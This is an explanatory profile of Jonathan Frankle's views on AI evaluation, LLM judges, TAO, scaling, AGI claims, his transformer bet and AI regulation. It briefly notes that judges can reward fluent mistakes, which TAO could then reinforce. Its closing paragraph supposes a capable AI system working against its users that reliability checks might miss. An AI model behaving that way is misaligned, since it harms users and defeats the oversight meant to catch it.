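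This also weakens the finding that C4 was the best collection, because that finding rests on tests that Frankle thought did not measure what mattered. He made sure that his mixture did at least as well as the English part of mC4, then stopped trying to raise the scores and aimed for variety by including code, scientific papers and Wikipedia.

Frankle's team tracked 15 or 20 automatic scores while MPT-7B trained, and also read its answers to a fixed set of requests. One request was for games that a three-year-old and a seven-year-old could play together. He said he learned more from watching this answer change than from the scores. People in the field call such informal judgments "vibes", and he said nobody should underrate them.

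By late 2025, Frankle was making fun of judging models by "vibes", or personal impressions. In a Databricks talk, *Measure AI Quality*, he described a customer that wanted to move to the next version of Claude. When he asked how the company would know whether the new version was safe to adopt, it replied that its "vibes guy" was on vacation and would check when he got back. Frankle admitted that Databricks often worked the same way. A company can't run a product for thousands of people on one employee's impressions, but he still thinks vibes are fine for a first demonstration, so his view has changed less than the jokes suggest.

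His larger claim in the talk was that a lack of good measurement holds back the adoption of AI more than a lack of raw intelligence does. He said people write thousand-word prompts, try them on a couple of inputs and release them to 10,000 people, which no programmer would do with a thousand-line program. Two people who edit the same prompt break each other's work, and a better model can make a product worse because the prompt was tuned for the old one. Many projects produce a good demonstration but disappear before regular use, in what he calls the "Bermuda triangle". In January 2026 he told Radical Ventures' class that researchers keep advising companies to build evaluations, although the field has no mature methods for evaluating many real tasks.

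He offered examples from customers but no figures, and Databricks sells tools for measurement. The two obstacles are also hard to separate. A company that can't measure its AI system doesn't know whether a smarter model would fix the problems, and if it could measure the system well, it might well find that the model isn't smart enough.

### How to build an LLM judge

Frankle's main answer is the LLM judge, which he thinks is worth using only after people have checked it against human graders. He described the process for a fairly simple application, with a health chatbot as one of his examples:

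1. Build a rough version of the chatbot that works some of the time.
2. Collect questions that real users would ask. Five or ten are enough to begin with, and 100 to 200 is the eventual goal. Nobody has to write model answers.
3. Write down what a good answer is. The chatbot's answers should be medically correct, they should fit the user's own data, and they must not amount to medical advice, which would interest the regulator.
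4. Have at least three experts score the chatbot's answers from one to five on each point. They then discuss where they differ, rewrite the guidelines and score again until they mostly agree on 50 to 100 examples.
5. Give a language model the same guidelines and the same answers to score, and treat it as a fourth grader. If agreement within the group stays high, the judge is ready to score new answers.

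For the agreement, Frankle uses measures named after the researcher Klaus Krippendorff. The best known is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Graders who always agree get an α of 1, and graders who score at random get about 0. If they disagree a fifth as much as chance would predict, α is 0.8. When the judge lowers α, software can automatically rewrite the judge's instructions and keep the versions that agree better with the experts. Someone should then test the judge on examples the software didn't use, because the agreement may only show that the instructions fit the examples it did use.

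At the fourth step, people often find that they disagree about which answers are good, a problem that has nothing to do with AI. Frankle has seen this happen to two people who had written a prompt together and both approved of it. A prompt can be read in several ways, whereas programmers reviewing code can at least agree on what it does. The work also never ends. When Google put AI summaries above its search results, people began to type questions instead of keywords, and any test based on the old searches went out of date. He says people need more sophisticated methods for long conversations and for agents that take thousands of steps.

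A known weakness of these judges is that they can reward style. Liu, Zaharia and Datta warn in *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge with Grading Notes* that a judge without specialist knowledge may favor fluent answers. Their example is programming on Databricks, which requires details that seldom appear in a model's training data. Their solution is to give the judge notes on what to look for in an answer. Frankle's solution is to compare the judge with experts. This should expose a judge that favors fluency, provided that the examples include some fluent but wrong answers.

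Databricks' *Align judges with humans* reports that adjusting a judge improves its agreement with experts by 30 to 50%. The result depends on the starting point. A judge that agreed with the experts half the time would reach 75% at best, and would still differ from them on one answer in four. The procedure in Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback* also differs from Frankle's in that the judge scores first and the experts then correct it. This saves time, but experts who have already seen a score may be inclined to let it stand.

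Databricks had put judges at the centre of a product, Agent Bricks, in June 2025. When a customer asks for an agent to do a particular task, the software creates judges whose scores help train the agent. "Getting labeled data is really hard for humans," Frankle said in SiliconANGLE's *How Databricks' Agent Bricks uses AI to judge AI* (2025). "But getting a judge is not that hard." Half a year later he warned his audience that measurement is a lot of work. Both statements can be true, because experts need to score perhaps a hundred answers for a judge, while ordinary fine-tuning often takes thousands of worked examples.

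### TAO

The same reasoning led to TAO (Test-time Adaptive Optimization), which Databricks released in March 2025. Frankle is one of its authors. In Will Knight's Wired article on TAO, *Databricks Has a Trick That Lets AI Models Improve Themselves* (2025), Frankle said that companies' main problem was messy data. He said every company has some data, but none arrives with clean examples ready for fine-tuning. VentureBeat's *The TAO of data* calls the months that companies spend preparing such examples a "data labeling tax".

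TAO needs only the questions. The model writes several answers to each one, and a separate scoring model, DBRM, rates them. Databricks then uses those ratings for reinforcement learning. As people use the improved model, they supply new questions for another round.

The method works because even a weak model often gets something right if it has enough tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then

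chance of at least one good answer in N tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a model has a 30% chance of giving a good answer on each try, it has a 94% chance of giving at least one in eight independent tries. The scoring model has to pick out the good answer, and training then teaches the original model to give it on the first try. All the extra computing happens during training, so the finished model costs no more to run.

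Wired reported that TAO raised a small Llama model's score on FinanceBench, a test of questions about company filings, from 68.4% to 82.8%. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini scored 82.1%. The gains were smaller when Databricks tried to improve models at many kinds of work at once, using 175,000 prompts. Databricks' *TAO* reports gains of 2.4 and 4 percentage points for two larger Llama models, and no gains in coding.

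Databricks also says that TAO beat ordinary fine-tuning on thousands of labelled examples. For FinanceBench, though, those examples were 7,200 synthetic questions, so that comparison didn't test TAO against fine-tuning on questions written by people. The phrase "without labeled data" also needs qualifying because, according to Wired, Databricks had trained DBRM to predict which answers people would prefer. The customer can skip the labelling because Databricks has already paid for some of it, but the customer still depends on how DBRM scores answers. If DBRM gives high scores to fluent mistakes, TAO will train the model to make them. By Frankle's rule, other researchers should believe the results once they have reproduced them, and for that they would need DBRM or a scoring model as good.

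## What does he say about AI hype, and how have his forecasts held up?

Near the end of the May 2023 interview, the hosts of Latent Space asked Frankle for one message listeners should remember. "Stay balanced," he said. He criticised both the people who feed the hype and those who react so strongly against it that they deny what AI can do. He thought researchers had built extraordinarily useful tools but weren't "anywhere close" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental work.

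A few minutes earlier, he had admitted to underestimating AI. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters, he assumed that such models couldn't keep improving just by getting bigger. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger, and he thought it was only slightly better at writing text. In his defence, he said almost everyone had made the same mistake; otherwise Google, Facebook and Microsoft would have built great language models before OpenAI did. That's a fair excuse, but having misjudged scaling twice, he has reason to be careful about how far away AGI is. He did say he no longer tried to think more than a year ahead.

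### AGI

Frankle's later remarks focus more on whether companies need AGI than on when it will arrive. In early 2025, he told Madrona that Databricks believes in "data intelligence" rather than general intelligence. Believers in general intelligence expect one system to handle nearly every problem with little adjustment. Frankle thinks a company's AI should be shaped around its own data and ways of working. This view also suits Databricks commercially, since it stores other companies' data. Frankle admitted that his contrast between the two approaches was "very polemic" and that the truth would lie somewhere in between.

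His chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, went much further at the Databricks summit in June 2026. "We believe that AGI is already here," he said (Albertson, 2026, *The AGI moment?*). Ghodsi said that AI was smart enough and that the remaining problem was getting it into organisations, where context, cost and control held it back. Frankle had made a similar practical point that January in his class for startup founders. He thinks companies have enough talent but lack confidence, measurement and proof, according to Radical Ventures' *Jonathan Frankle on the Future of Enterprise AI*. Neither argument requires AGI to exist. Ghodsi offered no test of his claim that it does, and he made the claim in a keynote that launched products for the obstacles he listed.

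Frankle gave no date in 2023, so nobody can judge "anywhere close" simply right or wrong. According to TubeGraph's automated summary, he said on Unsupervised Learning in November 2024 that the industry owes the public scientific honesty and shouldn't promise superintelligence or give dates for it. Ghodsi's announcement doesn't fit that advice well.

### The debate about a scaling wall

In December 2024, Frankle argued on stage that scaling had hit a wall, although he still believed that models could scale further. Latent Space had organised the debate during NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and the hosts considered Frankle the winner. His opponent was Dylan Patel, an analyst who follows the AI chip industry. In Latent Space's *2024 Year in Review*, Swyx explained that he had told Frankle to "play a character" because Patel had agreed to defend scaling, almost everyone in AI was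 on Patel's side, and somebody had to oppose him.

His own opinion a month earlier was less dramatic. When asked on Unsupervised Learning about spending $50 billion or more on future models, he said it was hard to predict whether the result would be superintelligence or a small improvement. He called the spending an experiment he was curious to watch.

People who said that scaling had hit a wall could mean two different things. One was that each improvement costs more than the last. The DeepMind researchers behind the Chinchilla rule fitted a formula for this, with N for parameters and D for training tokens:

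loss ≈ 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

For a model of MPT-7B's size, with seven billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 2.05. Making both numbers ten times larger takes a hundred times as much computing and lowers the loss to about 1.87. Doing it again lowers the loss to about 1.78, half the improvement of the first increase. Each increase helps less than the one before, but a company with enough money can keep lowering the loss.

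The other meaning was that the text was running out. The largest model in that example would need 100 trillion tokens, and there may not be that much good text. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, said in November 2024 that training on huge amounts of internet data seemed to have "genuinely hit a wall", according to Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley*. Scale AI sold data made or labelled by people, and AI labs would need more of it if he was right. But Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made much the same point at NeurIPS in the week of the debate.

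Swyx thought money was another limit. He had heard that OpenAI wanted to raise more than the $6.6 billion it got that year. The company would have to pay for a larger pretrained model in advance, whereas letting a model reason for longer before it answers spreads the cost over its use and customers pay that cost.

This kind of reasoning helped AI keep improving. AI Engineer (2026) summarises a conference talk by Han, who saw fairly little progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In his reading, the length of task that models could handle had been doubling about every seven months, and reasoning models cut that to about three and a half. Over two years, tasks would become about 11 times as long at the slower rate and about 116 times as long at the faster one. He warned that the faster growth could also level off.

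Pretraining hadn't stopped improving either. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, the investor Tomasz Tunguz reported that it beat GPT-5.1 on 19 of 20 benchmarks. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited improvements in both pretraining and the training that follows it, and saw no limit ahead. Tunguz took this as proof that the scaling laws for pretraining still held. But he also wrote that Gemini 3 had the same number of parameters as the model before it. If so, Google improved the model without making it bigger, which is closer to what Frankle had hoped for at MosaicML than to what OpenAI had shown with GPT-3. The side Frankle was assigned in the debate had a reasonable point about one method in 2024 but was wrong about AI progress as a whole.

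### The bet on transformers

Frankle chose his side in a bet with Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell. He wins if a "Transformer-like model" still has the best results on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027, according to *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market on the bet.

Rush wrote *The Annotated Transformer*, a popular guide that explains the transformer design next to working code. He also wrote a guide to S4, a rival design called a state-space model. In the CS224U podcast's *Podcast episode: Sasha Rush* (2022), he said that transformers had clearly improved machine translation, but that he couldn't have foreseen how important they would become elsewhere.

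The rivals' main attraction is their cost on long texts. Attention compares each token with every token before it, so n tokens need about n²/2 comparisons. A text of 4,000 tokens needs 8 million of them, and a text of 65,000 tokens needs about 2.1 billion. The text is 16 times longer, but the work is 264 times greater. A state-space model instead keeps a running summary, h, and updates it once for each new token, x:

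new h = A × old h + B × x

Sixteen times as much text then takes only sixteen times as much work. But everything the model will need later has to fit into h, which has a fixed size, while attention can go back to any earlier token.

Frankle's reasons for his bet were mostly historical. On Latent Space, he pointed out that researchers still used convolutional networks, an older design for images, and that recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time, had lasted decades. Transformers had already been in use for six years, so he saw no reason they shouldn't last another four. He told Weights & Biases that researchers had tried many alternatives to attention with varying success, but none had replaced it, and that attention took little computation compared with the rest of the network.

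Venigalla added another reason, that popular models always run fast on the chips of their day because nobody would have developed them otherwise. Transformers suit GPUs extremely well, so a new design has to beat them on hardware that favours transformers, or wait for different hardware.

The weak point of the bet is the word "like". Venigalla noticed that the result depends on what counts as attention. Frankle joked that Rush had better be generous, and replied that even a plain, fully connected network is just a transformer with very simple attention, a definition under which Frankle could hardly lose. Rush has been fairly generous about mixtures of experts. According to a Manifold user who asked him, he counts them as transformers if the experts are transformers.

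Hybrids are harder to classify. Another Manifold user asked how the bet would treat Jamba, which uses state-space layers for most of its network and attention for the rest. The distinction is unclear even in theory, because some state-space models can be rewritten as a simplified form of attention.

With less than four weeks to go, Frankle will almost certainly win the bet. No design without attention has taken the lead in language tasks, and a hybrid that keeps some attention is still "transformer-like" in the ordinary sense. However, the companies with the best closed models don't publish their full designs, so Rush could question whether anyone can verify this.

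Forecasters have mostly favoured Frankle, though by very different margins. The forecasting site Metaculus opened a question in May 2024 on whether transformers would still lead on that date, and in November 2025 the question's 19 forecasters gave them a 98% chance. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the chance was 56% in August 2025 and 64% the following April. Doubts about hybrids may explain some of the gap. One Manifold user stopped betting against Frankle because he expected researchers to stop looking for new designs and work on reinforcement learning instead.

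### Two forecasts from 2023

Frankle also predicted on Latent Space that by the end of 2023 MosaicML could train a model as good as GPT-3 for $100,000, and he told the hosts to "hold me to that". Earlier in the conversation he had been more careful, calling the figure a challenge he had set Venigalla rather than a promise.

Venigalla explained where the savings would come from. The starting point was about $500,000. Nvidia's new H100 chips should at least halve the cost, and storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 might halve it again:

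$500,000 ÷ 2 ÷ 2 = $125,000

The rest could come from changes to the network, such as a mixture of experts.

MosaicML doesn't seem to have announced that it reached the target that year, but Frankle's forecast of how quickly costs would fall was out by only about four months. In April 2024, Shen and colleagues reported in *JetMoE* that they had trained a model for less than $100,000 that beat the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, which was roughly as good as GPT-3 on MMLU. They used H100s and a mixture of experts, as Venigalla had suggested.

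His other forecast did much worse. He said GPT-4 wouldn't reach a context of 65,000 tokens "for a very long time". The context is the amount of text a model can take in at once. He argued that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 and hadn't even widely released its 32,000-token version. But in November 2023, less than six months after the episode came out, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo with a context of 128,000 tokens.

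His reasoning was sound for many models of the time. They learned a separate set of numbers for each position in the text, up to a maximum that was usually about 2,000, and had nothing to use for the positions after that. MosaicML avoided the problem with a method called ALiBi, which lowers a token's attention score according to how far back it is:

score = match between the two tokens − m × distance

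If m is 0.01, a token 100 places back loses one point and a token 1,000 places back loses ten. The same rule works at any distance, so MosaicML could train a model on shorter texts and extend it to longer ones later. Venigalla said ALiBi also made long training runs much more stable. ALiBi and a faster way of computing attention that used less memory together let StoryWriter handle 65,000 tokens and more. Frankle said the only real limit was memory, and that the company had advertised 84,000 because it didn't expect people to need more.

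He was right that the original GPT-4's context window would be hard to extend, and OpenAI never sold it with more than 32,000 tokens. But he overlooked that OpenAI could release a new version. Another of his remarks from the same interview held up better. He said that if anyone quoted him as saying 64,000 tokens was all people needed, he would be wrong, because somebody always gets more ambitious.

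### How much work can companies give to AI?

Frankle told Madrona in early 2025 that companies were at different stages of the same cycle. The first to adopt AI had expected far too much when ChatGPT came out, struggled in 2024 to make it reliable, and were now getting useful work from it. More cautious companies were still struggling. Some still believed AI would solve all their problems, and he predicted they would be "very disappointed in a year and very productive in two years".

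Frankle advised companies to start with very small experiments. He told Unsupervised Learning that a company can try a prompt on an existing model for about 20 cents and should spend more only when the results justify it. He thinks AI suits two kinds of work. One is work such as brainstorming or marketing, where there are many good answers and a mistake does little harm. The other is work where an answer takes a long time to produce but is quick to check. He warned against expecting perfection, such as 99.999% reliability, which means one failure in 100,000 tries. A system that is right 95% of the time fails 5,000 times in as many tries.

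He used programming to illustrate the second kind. He said a programmer can accept or reject a few lines suggested by AI almost mechanically, but checking a lot of AI-written code may be nearly as hard as writing it.

Frankle told Madrona that the companies furthest along had cut their work with AI into very small tasks. Through trial and error, they had learned how big a system they could build before it became unreliable, and when to hand a task to a person. He expected further progress to take a long time. In theory, a computer that ran on punch cards could calculate anything a modern one can, but programmers needed some 50 years to learn how to build large, reliable systems. He thinks people are at a similarly early stage with AI.

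Frankle's prediction for the late adopters has a few months left, and it looks optimistic. *Databricks & the Future of the Firm* (Horowitz and McGuiness, 2026) describes the automation of ordinary company tasks as still "on the cusp of happening", and calls it "a big if" whether organisations can adapt. Horowitz's firm has invested in Databricks, so it would gain from saying that the change was already here.

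### Risk and regulation

Frankle has worked on AI policy for most of his career. "If I'm going to make messes, I have to clean them up," he told Weights & Biases. He wants policymakers to hear from the people who build the technology about what is coming, so that they can adapt quickly. He helped the OECD develop its AI principles in 2019 and, according to The Gradient, was helping it put them into practice in 2023. Under these principles, which aren't legally binding, governments and developers should make AI fair, transparent, safe and accountable.

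He told Unsupervised Learning that AI researchers should take part in policy as a service to society, not just to protect their own interests, and should be open about their biases. According to TubeGraph's summary, he thinks regulators should decide use by use whether a system is reliable enough, think carefully about what standard it has to meet, and be extremely cautious in areas such as policing, medicine and self-driving cars, where mistakes can ruin lives. He thinks it is acceptable for a society to stay "technologically backwards" in some areas while it works out how to use AI well. That is an unusual view for an AI company executive, and it fits his early work on police face recognition.

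Frankle wants society to reconsider the standards it sets for people as well as for machines. Setting an error rate for a machine makes people ask what error rate they accept from a doctor or a driver, and often nobody has measured that. He didn't say whether a machine should have to match the average person, the best person or something stricter, which regulators would have to decide before writing a rule.

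He says very little about catastrophic risk from AI or about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The closest he came on Latent Space was saying that researchers need cheap experiments to find out what makes models safe and reliable. His ideas about regulation deal with people who put an unreliable system to a bad use. They don't cover a capable system that works against its users, and checking a model's reliability separately for each use wouldn't necessarily reveal such a system.
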